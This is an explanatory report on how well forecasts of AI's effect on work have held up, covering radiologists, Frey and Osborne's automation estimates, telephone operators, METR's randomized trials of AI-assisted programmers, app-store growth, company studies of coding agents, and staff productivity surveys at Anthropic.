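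The number of radiologists also depends on how many doctors train for the job, which takes five or six years after medical school. Pay and vacancies are therefore better evidence of demand. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. A recruiting firm counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 technologists, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

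Critics of Hinton often mention the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, whose radiology staff has grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is more than five times the national growth rate, so the clinic is a poor guide to the whole profession. Forecasts for the profession are modest. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years. Government economists project that radiology employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

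In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. He was partly right about image analysis. By 2022 Handel could cite numerous papers in which AI matched or outperformed radiologists and other medical professionals at interpreting images. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was much worse than his forecast about the technology, because it was sound only if reading images was most of the job and demand stayed flat.

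### Why faster reading did not reduce demand

Radiologists also consult with other physicians and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Herpfer argues that when software takes over one or two parts of such a job, the doctor spends more time on the rest. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, also keep physicians involved by paying for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system working alone missed a tumor.

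Some tools save less time than they seem to. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says that software for detecting abnormalities can even slow radiologists down, because they have to check which detections are real (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). He also told Smithsonian magazine that AI will make some mistakes a human would not, even where it is more reliable on average. The radiologist then has to review many correct answers to find the rare wrong one.

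Other tools do save time. A Mayo radiologist says an AI tool for kidney images saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), though this is a self-report and she helped develop the tool. Rad AI, which sells software for drafting part of the radiologist's report, says its software saves close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would let a radiologist read about 11 percent more scans. But radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so even a tool that worked as advertised would have covered less than half of the increase. Caseloads grew partly because the population is aging, more people have health insurance, and AI itself has made some scans cheaper and faster to produce.

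Jeff Chang, who cofounded Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies a night as an emergency radiologist. He says the idea of replacing the whole profession never made much sense. His opinion deserves more weight than most because he knows the job and would profit from making larger claims for his software.

Demand doesn't always grow, though, and one Chinese company has done much of what Hinton expected. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, which sells annual health checks, mostly to employers. It used to have about 400 radiologists spread over more than 150 branches. An AI system now reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, and then a radiologist reviews the whole image. Most of the radiologists now work in 16 regional centers. iKang handles the same 8 million or so images a year with 160 radiologists, so each one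 reads about 50,000 instead of 20,000.

iKang estimates that AI cut reading time by about half, which on its own would have let 200 radiologists do the work of 400. Pooling the work probably explains much of the remaining reduction, because a branch with two radiologists can't lend them to another branch on a quiet day. The company mostly kept its more experienced radiologists and raised their pay. It also reports fewer missed diagnoses.

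These are the company's own figures, and Gong and colleagues don't say what happened to the radiologists who left, who may have found work in hospitals. Still, the case suggests when Hinton's reasoning holds. iKang's radiologists did little besides read routine images, and the number of scans depended on how many employees its clients sent for a check-up, so faster reading did not bring in more work. Radiologists at a US hospital have other duties, and faster reading there can bring in more work.

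### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The most famous forecast of the period, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), covered almost the whole US labor market. It estimated that 47 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

In "The Future of Employment", Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started with 702 occupations from a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities each job requires. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labeled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving each a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They asked whether the tasks could be specified well enough, given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. They based the labels on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department and on the job descriptions,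 so people who knew the technology were judging work that most of them had never done.

Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine features of a job that they thought made it hard to automate. These included finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The model gives each occupation a score *f* and converts it into a probability:

probability that the occupation is automatable = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

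A score of zero gives a 50 percent probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. "The Future of Employment" classified occupations above 70 percent as high-risk and those below 30 percent as low-risk. High-risk occupations had 47 percent of the jobs, medium-risk ones 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent. The 47 percent, about 65 million jobs, includes every job in an occupation with a probability of 71 percent and none in an occupation with a probability of 69 percent, so it is not an expected number of job losses.

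To test the model, they trained it on half of the labeled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation the experts had labeled automatable and one they had not, the model scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts' labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong. The model can smooth out an occasional odd label, but if all the experts underestimated how hard it is to drive a truck in the snow, it will learn their mistake and apply it to similar jobs.

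Frey and Osborne also wrote that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, because they left out new demand and new kinds of work. Many readers ignored this, and Frey and Osborne encouraged them to by also suggesting that the probabilities could be read as a rough timeline, on which the riskiest occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

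### Handel's check against actual employment

Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation, including Frey and Osborne, had used as examples of jobs at risk. He compared their employment in 2008 and 2018 with what the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. The table shows some of his results.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
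| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
| Laborers who move freight and stock | −1% | +27% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| All the listed occupations together | +8% | +8% |
| All US jobs | +10% | +7% |

As a group, the occupations thought to be at risk grew slightly faster than total US employment. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. Because of such machines, some observers suggested that fast food employment could fall by a quarter to a half by around 2030. By 2018 fast food employment was almost a million jobs higher than in 2008. Another writer credited a tax program with doing the work of "hundreds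 of thousands" of tax preparers, although the United States has never had even 100,000 of them.

Programmers and telemarketers did lose jobs quickly, but the Bureau's economists attributed most of the losses to causes other than AI. Companies moved programming work abroad, while caller ID and "do not call" lists made telemarketing harder. The official projections also missed the size of both declines. They were accurate for the whole group largely because errors for individual occupations canceled out.

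Handel singles out ten listed occupations that earlier kinds of computing had barely affected, since any losses there would point more clearly to AI and robots. Employment in this group grew by 13.9 percent, but fast food workers and freight laborers accounted for 86 percent of the added jobs. The other eight occupations, which include truck drivers, janitors and financial advisors, grew by a combined 3.4 percent, about half the national rate. This is far from mass displacement, but it doesn't show that jobs said to be at risk were thriving.

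The review also provides a base rate for steep job losses. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 80, or roughly one in eight, lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. These occupations tended to be small and together had only about 6 percent of all jobs in 1999. A forecaster who hears that an occupation will lose half its jobs in twenty years should start from roughly this base rate and ask what makes that occupation different.

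### Truck and taxi drivers

Frey and Osborne placed most transportation workers in the first wave of automation, partly because companies were already developing self-driving cars. In 2019 the United States had about 2.0 million heavy truck drivers, more than in 2008, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected slightly more by 2029. Some of the more alarming estimates of the effect of self-driving trucks wrongly used a category of three million drivers that includes delivery and sales workers. Only about 1.7 million of them were heavy truck drivers, and some of those drive cement trucks and other vehicles that rarely make the long highway trips that would be easiest to automate.

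Since then, driverless taxis have started to carry paying passengers in several American cities. The builders were right that computers would learn to drive, but too optimistic about when. The effect on taxi drivers is harder to tell, because many are self-employed and so do not appear in the monthly payroll survey. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so their forecast for drivers is late but has not been refuted.

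### Telephone operators

Automation did eliminate one large occupation, telephone operator, almost completely. In the early 1900s, callers asked an operator, nearly always a young woman, to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 operators made up about 2 percent of the US female workforce, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Automatic switching let callers dial the number themselves.

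The first automatic telephone exchange opened in Indiana in 1892. Price (2019) explains in *Goodbye, Operator* why AT&T's Bell companies, which dominated the industry, did not want the equipment. Their operators knew customers by name, took messages and called the police in an emergency, and Bell's managers thought no machine could match this. They changed their minds after the First World War, when operators' wages rose steeply and the equipment had improved.

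In 1917 AT&T's engineers projected that automatic switching would reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. Their estimate proved to be a good one where AT&T installed the technology. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched to dialing at different times between 1920 and 1940 and found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the change. They concentrated on smaller cities, which usually converted all at once, so this is not an exact test of the engineers' figure.

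The national total showed no sign of this for decades. It rose from about 178,000 operators in 1920 to 342,000 around 1950, because Americans were making many more calls and AT&T converted its network slowly. By 1960 it had fallen below 250,000. In 1964, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearing an end, reasoning that no machine in the foreseeable future could handle all the unusual calls operators still dealt with. An AT&T executive had also said that the company would need about as many operators as before, "perhaps more", even once almost every telephone had a dial (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). The Bell companies installed their first permanent electronic switching system in 1965. By 2018 the country had about 5,000 telephone operators.

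The people who knew the work best were therefore right for about thirty years and then badly wrong. Bell's managers correctly saw that operators did more than connect calls, just as radiologists say they do more than read scans. But most callers did not need the extra services enough for the companies to keep paying for them.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, another paper by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains why the change took so long. AT&T had built nearly every part of its business around its operators, so it had to reorganize the company before the new equipment was useful. Even then, automatic switching paid off only in larger markets until the technology improved. Such delays in adoption can last for decades after engineers have solved the technical problem.

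People also told reassuring stories about what happened to the telephone operators. In one account, 25 of 250 women who were losing their positions were about to marry anyway, nine of them supposedly on the day after the switch to automation. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* reports that census records show no increase in marriage among displaced operators. Ten years later, these women were less likely to be working than similar women in cities that had kept their switchboards, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paying jobs. Younger women who entered the labor market after the change were just as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, often as secretaries or in restaurants.

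Operators also changed jobs often, with up to 40 percent leaving each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose nearly two-thirds of its operators in two years without laying anyone off. An occupation can shrink this fast while few people report losing a job.

### Does the record still apply?

Many people infer from cases like radiology that current warnings about AI and jobs are probably exaggerated too. Past forecasters tended to mistake one task for a whole job, expect companies to adopt new tools quickly, and forget that demand could grow. Better AI doesn't automatically remove these obstacles to replacing workers. For example, a model that reads scans perfectly still cannot bill Medicare.

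However, Handel's employment figures end in 2019, before companies had anything like today's AI systems. Most of the tools he considered did one kind of task, such as vacuuming floors or sorting documents. Workers who lost one task could move on to others, and women who could no longer become telephone operators could become typists. If the same AI system can also do the other tasks in a job, and the tasks in the jobs people would move to, both options become more limited. Herpfer, who draws a reassuring lesson from radiology, makes an exception for AI that can do every part of a job. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that young women adjusted less well where demand for other work was weak, as it was during the Great Depression.

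The experts of 2013 also underestimated some of what AI would be able to do. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to hold back automation the longest, and they noted that chatbots still could not convince judges that they were human. AI systems now write fluent prose and prove new mathematical theorems, while robots still struggle to clean a hotel room. So builders don't always overestimate what AI will be able to do. They have misjudged which abilities would come first, and the early ones are those that office workers use.

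The reply is stronger on capability than on demand or the speed of adoption. Because AI is improving rapidly, tasks that are hard to automate now are less likely to protect an occupation. But that doesn't help a forecaster predict how quickly hospitals will reorganize, who will accept liability, or how many more scans patients will want once they are cheap. The older cases are still useful for those questions, though they don't all suggest that jobs are safe. Ten years have passed since Hinton's forecast, but ten years after the first automatic telephone exchange opened, AT&T had only begun to experiment with the equipment.

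## Software developers who felt faster than the clock showed

In early 2025 a randomized trial found that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When the same researchers tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, so many programmers refused to work without AI that the results became unreliable. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI now helps programmers finish more work, though the gain is smaller than many of them say.

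Programmers are a good group to study because their work leaves dated records. A developer saves each change to a program as a commit and bundles commits into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared code. The code and its history are stored in a repository. Researchers can count commits, pull requests and repositories, but the counts don't measure how useful the software is.

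### The early-2025 trial

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

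Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. If not, the developer could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet model. Developers usually recorded their screens, and noted how long each task took, including any changes reviewers asked for.

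Because the developers had described each task before the coin flip, AI could not make them look more productive by helping them write longer code or split one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Before the tasks, the developers predicted an effect of −24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had been −20 percent. The measured effect was +19 percent, with a confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data) from +2 to +39 percent. On a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 48, when they had actually needed 71.

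Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists METR asked predicted that AI would save 39 percent of the time, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. The measured slowdown already accounts for differences in task difficulty. The tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and a simple comparison of averages would have shown a slowdown of 34 percent.

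These developers knew fairly well which tasks would be long. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also supplied the times from which the researchers calculated the slowdown. But like other workers who estimate time saved, they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex. Much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down anywhere the AI could read. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up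 its code.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it also took less time, though the trial did not test this explanation.

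The researchers found evidence against six other possible causes, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor. They could not tell whether the remaining ten played a part. For example, developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join the study.

Sixteen people working on mature projects they knew well are a poor sample of programmers in general. Becker and colleagues said that AI might save substantial time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon save time even for developers like these. The trial took place just as programmers were beginning to adopt coding agents, which are AI systems that can read a project, edit its files and run its tests with little supervision. Agents have since changed the way many programmers work, so the 19 percent figure describes tools that developers have largely replaced. The trial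 is still strong evidence that skilled people can use a tool for dozens of hours and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### The developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025. The 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR again randomized whether they could use AI on each task. The table compares the results, which METR (2026) published in February.

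| Developers | Start of experiment | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI probably saved these developers time and that the estimates are likely too low.

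The reason is a selection effect that tended to exclude from the experiment the people and tasks for which AI might save the most time. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

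Leaving out the tasks that developers hold back could make the measured saving much too low. Suppose AI saves 4 percent of the time on the tasks they submit and 50 percent on the tasks they withhold, and that withheld tasks make up a fifth of their work. The true saving is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50, or about 13 percent, about three times the measured 4 percent. METR knows how many developers withheld tasks but not how much of their work those tasks represented, so it cannot correct for them.

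In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to roughly estimate how much time AI saved. The estimate was 6 percent across all tasks, 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. For the developer who benefited most, it was about 25 percent. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the upper end of those observed, which raised the overall estimate to about 20 percent. TFD deliberately chose high values, but 20 percent is still not an upper limit, because the experiment measured nothing close to a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

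The refusals were also evidence, though of a kind the trial could not record. METR was offering $50 an hour for work on projects and tasks that the developers chose themselves, so those who refused gave up money to keep using AI. Fewer people would do that than would say in a survey that AI had made them faster. If AI were still slowing most of these developers down, one would expect fewer refusals.

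Developers' refusals to work without AI are good evidence that they had come to value it more, but weaker evidence that it made them much faster. People can prefer a tool for reasons other than speed, as many in the first trial seem to have done. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and a car ride saves effort as well as time. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, which probably drove some people away by itself. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much more.

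The experiment had other problems that will affect any similar trial. Some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

### Speed gain and value gain

METR turned to other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. About a quarter were software engineers, and most of the others were researchers, academics, students, founders or managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. A separate question about value was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's.

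The median speed gain was 3 times, and the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ widely because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken a long time by hand but isn't very important to the project.

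The choice of tasks matters even before anyone asks what the work is worth. Imagine a programmer who used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and whose coding becomes four times as fast:

- The old day's work now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings. She can do eight hours of work in five, a gain of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times.
- If she keeps coding for four hours, she produces what used to take 16 hours, and still attends four hours of meetings. This is a gain of 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times.
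- If the 12 extra hours' worth of code is only a quarter as valuable as the code she wrote before, it counts as three hours. Her value gain is (4 + 4 + 3) ÷ 8, or about 1.4 times.

She could honestly report any of these figures, or say that AI makes her four times as fast. A forecaster estimating how much more a company will produce needs the third figure.

A related study by a METR researcher shows the same problem in 5,305 real work sessions in which seven of METR's technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work, and the researcher divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The researcher considers these soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because people use AI on the tasks where it helps most. In a sample of eight pull requests from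 one staff member, about half of the work would not have happened without AI. The model also tended to overestimate how long people would have needed. When several staff members estimated their own gains, every answer was lower than the calculated one, so self-reported gains are not always higher than calculated ones.

METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected and underestimated their gains, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

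METR then looked closely at the seven people who had reported value gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions that did not fit what METR knew about AI agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

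Looking back, the respondents also put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR was running its first trial that month, in which AI slowed developers down. The two groups were mostly different people in different jobs, so the respondents' memories could be accurate, but the comparison is a reason for caution. The low response rate is another reason, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with something impressive to report may have been keener to answer.

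### When developers underestimated the gain

In an earlier trial, programmers made the opposite error and underestimated how much AI had sped them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes how researchers hired programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and asked them all to write a basic web server. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56 percent faster than the others, with a confidence interval from 21 to 89 percent. They estimated that Copilot had made them about 35 percent more productive.

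In both trials, developers guessed a moderate gain of between 20 and 35 percent, while the measured effect was a large gain in one and a loss in the other, so they were not overestimating by a fixed amount. People may report what they generally believe about AI and adjust too little for the task in front of them. Two trials are not enough to establish this, but if it is right, self-reports are weak evidence of which tasks AI speeds up.

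The difference between the measured effects is easier to explain. Becker and colleagues note that a basic web server is unlike most software work and that AI models were probably trained on many examples of one. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, suggest more generally that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature projects. They offer this as a conjecture because no study they reviewed was designed to test it.

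The first METR trial also seems less typical when compared with many other studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) collected 167 findings from studies of AI coding assistants and productivity. Among findings based on developers' perceptions, 71 percent were positive and 7 percent negative. Among those based on objective measurements, 55 percent were positive and 14 percent negative. Part of the gap between perceptions and measurements comes from how researchers ask. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity might mean that it had no effect or that it reduced it.

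Because the studies measured productivity in many different ways, Wittig and colleagues could compare only the direction of the findings. Their percentages therefore do not show how much a typical self-report exaggerates.

### Did more software appear?

The developer Mike Judge argued in September 2025 that if AI makes programmers much faster, there should be more software, which anyone can check without asking programmers how they feel. He had been an early enthusiast for AI coding and had recently told someone that it made him about 25 percent faster. After reading about METR's trial, he timed his own work with and without AI, as he described in *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025). He found no statistically significant difference and calculated that he would need another four months of data to get a clear answer.

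He then looked for "shovelware", cheap software produced in large quantities. He argued that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, new apps, games and websites should have been flooding the market, but his charts showed no such surge. In *I've got your shovelware right here*, Searls (2025) objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thought the tools had become good enough to matter.

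The surge in new apps came soon afterwards, at least in Apple's App Store, where two research firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, count new releases. Tilley (2026) reported Sensor Tower's figures, and TechSpot (2026) later added a comparison with the record year of 2016. Appfigures published its annual count in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), and MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reported Appfigures' figure for early 2026.

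| New apps in the App Store | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, the previous peak | 890,000 | Over 1 million |
| 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | 557,000 |
| Growth in 2025 | 30% | 24% |
| Growth in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 84% | 60% |

The firms report different amounts but agree that a long decline ended in 2025 and that growth then accelerated. TechSpot reported that submissions had doubled in the first half of 2026 and that the year's total was on course to pass a million. Judge's observation was a fair argument when he made it but was out of date within months. A forecaster who took the lack of new apps as proof that AI coding was mostly hype would have missed the change.

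The growth in new apps still does not show that professional developers have become faster. According to TechSpot, most of it came from people with little or no coding experience. Someone who can now build an app for the first time has gained a great deal, but that gain is not evidence of how long an experienced engineer takes to fix a bug. The growth also does not show that many people want the apps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found moderately more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. In an article on the paper, MIT Sloan reports that downloads and reviews did not rise to match either.

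Demirer and colleagues also tracked developers' output at successive stages of production. After developers adopted autonomous coding agents, their commits rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. A developer could truthfully say that AI had nearly tripled the code they wrote, even though the amount of software reaching customers grew much less.

They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as testing and polishing a product. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low. A standard formula with that elasticity, if both kinds of effort matter equally, is

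output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output increases by 24 percent. Even an unlimited *A* raises it by only 26 percent, because people can't test and finish products any faster. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a huge gain in one step can add so little to the whole.

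Records from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests software when developers change it, suggest a similar bottleneck. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, CircleCI analyzed 28 million of these automated runs and found that activity rose by 59 percent. For the median team, though, activity fell by 7 percent on the main branch, the version of the code that teams normally release from. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A successful build doesn't prove that the software is good, either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an AI agent's code that had passed its numerical tests.

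### Newer evidence on coding agents

Recent randomized evidence on agents is thin. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. When everyone then had to extend the program without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for their better starting code. Most of them still preferred the agent. The study used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and did not compare AI with working unaided, so it cannot give a current estimate of the gain from AI.

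The best recent figures come from companies' own records. At one medium-sized software company, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for other trends, it used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience, to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been.

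The company as a whole nearly doubled its output by April 2026. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just cut their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. But the company did not have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence that quality held up.

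The gain was mostly in repositories that the company had created since 2022, with barely any in older ones. This fits Michels and colleagues' conjecture and METR's first trial, where the projects averaged ten years old. Other researchers have found that a team's previous tools also matter. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), open-source projects that adopted agents without having used AI tools before made 36 percent more commits, while those that already used AI made 3 percent more, which is not clearly different from zero.

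Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors when the company offered them newer agents in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who were using the agents in the second week of January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on engineers who never used them. The users merged 24 percent more than estimated, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was still 20 percent in March and April, so it was not just early enthusiasm. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025, they correctly found no effect.

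Neither company assigned AI at random, and the engineers who chose to use it may have become more productive anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells one of the agents they studied. They consider their company an unusually favorable case because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Both studies count pull requests, which can increase faster than the value of the software.

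This evidence suggests that in early 2026 a professional developer with a coding agent finished about 25 percent more changes than without one, and plausibly between 10 and 50 percent more. This is much larger than the effect of earlier tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output by only 3.6 percent. Agents have improved since April, so the gain is probably larger in late 2026, unless a shortage of reviewers has held it back. The gain in value is harder to measure and may well be smaller.

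A developer who finishes 24 percent more changes in the same hours spends about 19 percent less time on each one. In METR's first trial, in 2025, developers believed AI had reduced their time by almost exactly that much, when it had slowed them down.

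## Staff reports of faster research inside AI companies

People who build AI models are among their heaviest users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff there have reported that AI makes them 2, then 4, and most recently 12 times as productive. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

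These reports matter outside Anthropic because faster research would bring more capable models sooner, and so change other people's jobs faster. They also matter for safety because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other resources.

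### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has asked its staff how much more productive AI makes them. The median answer was 2 times and the mean was above 3, according to a passage that the forum user wunan quoted from one of the company's earlier system cards (documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks). A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. For example, if 17 people answered 2 times and one answered 20, the mean would be 3.

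By March 2026 the median answer was 4 times. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on average they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Staff could see how their colleagues had voted, so some may have copied them. METR, which reviewed the polls, treated them as very loose evidence.

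In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt says he would expect much faster AI progress if the 4x figure were right. He would rather survey only employees who know exactly what each productivity measure means and are interested in forecasting AI. This would reduce misunderstandings but add a selection effect, since people interested in forecasting AI may already have strong views about how fast it is improving.

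In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR criticized this survey in May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 45 percent would have given the same answer. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent.

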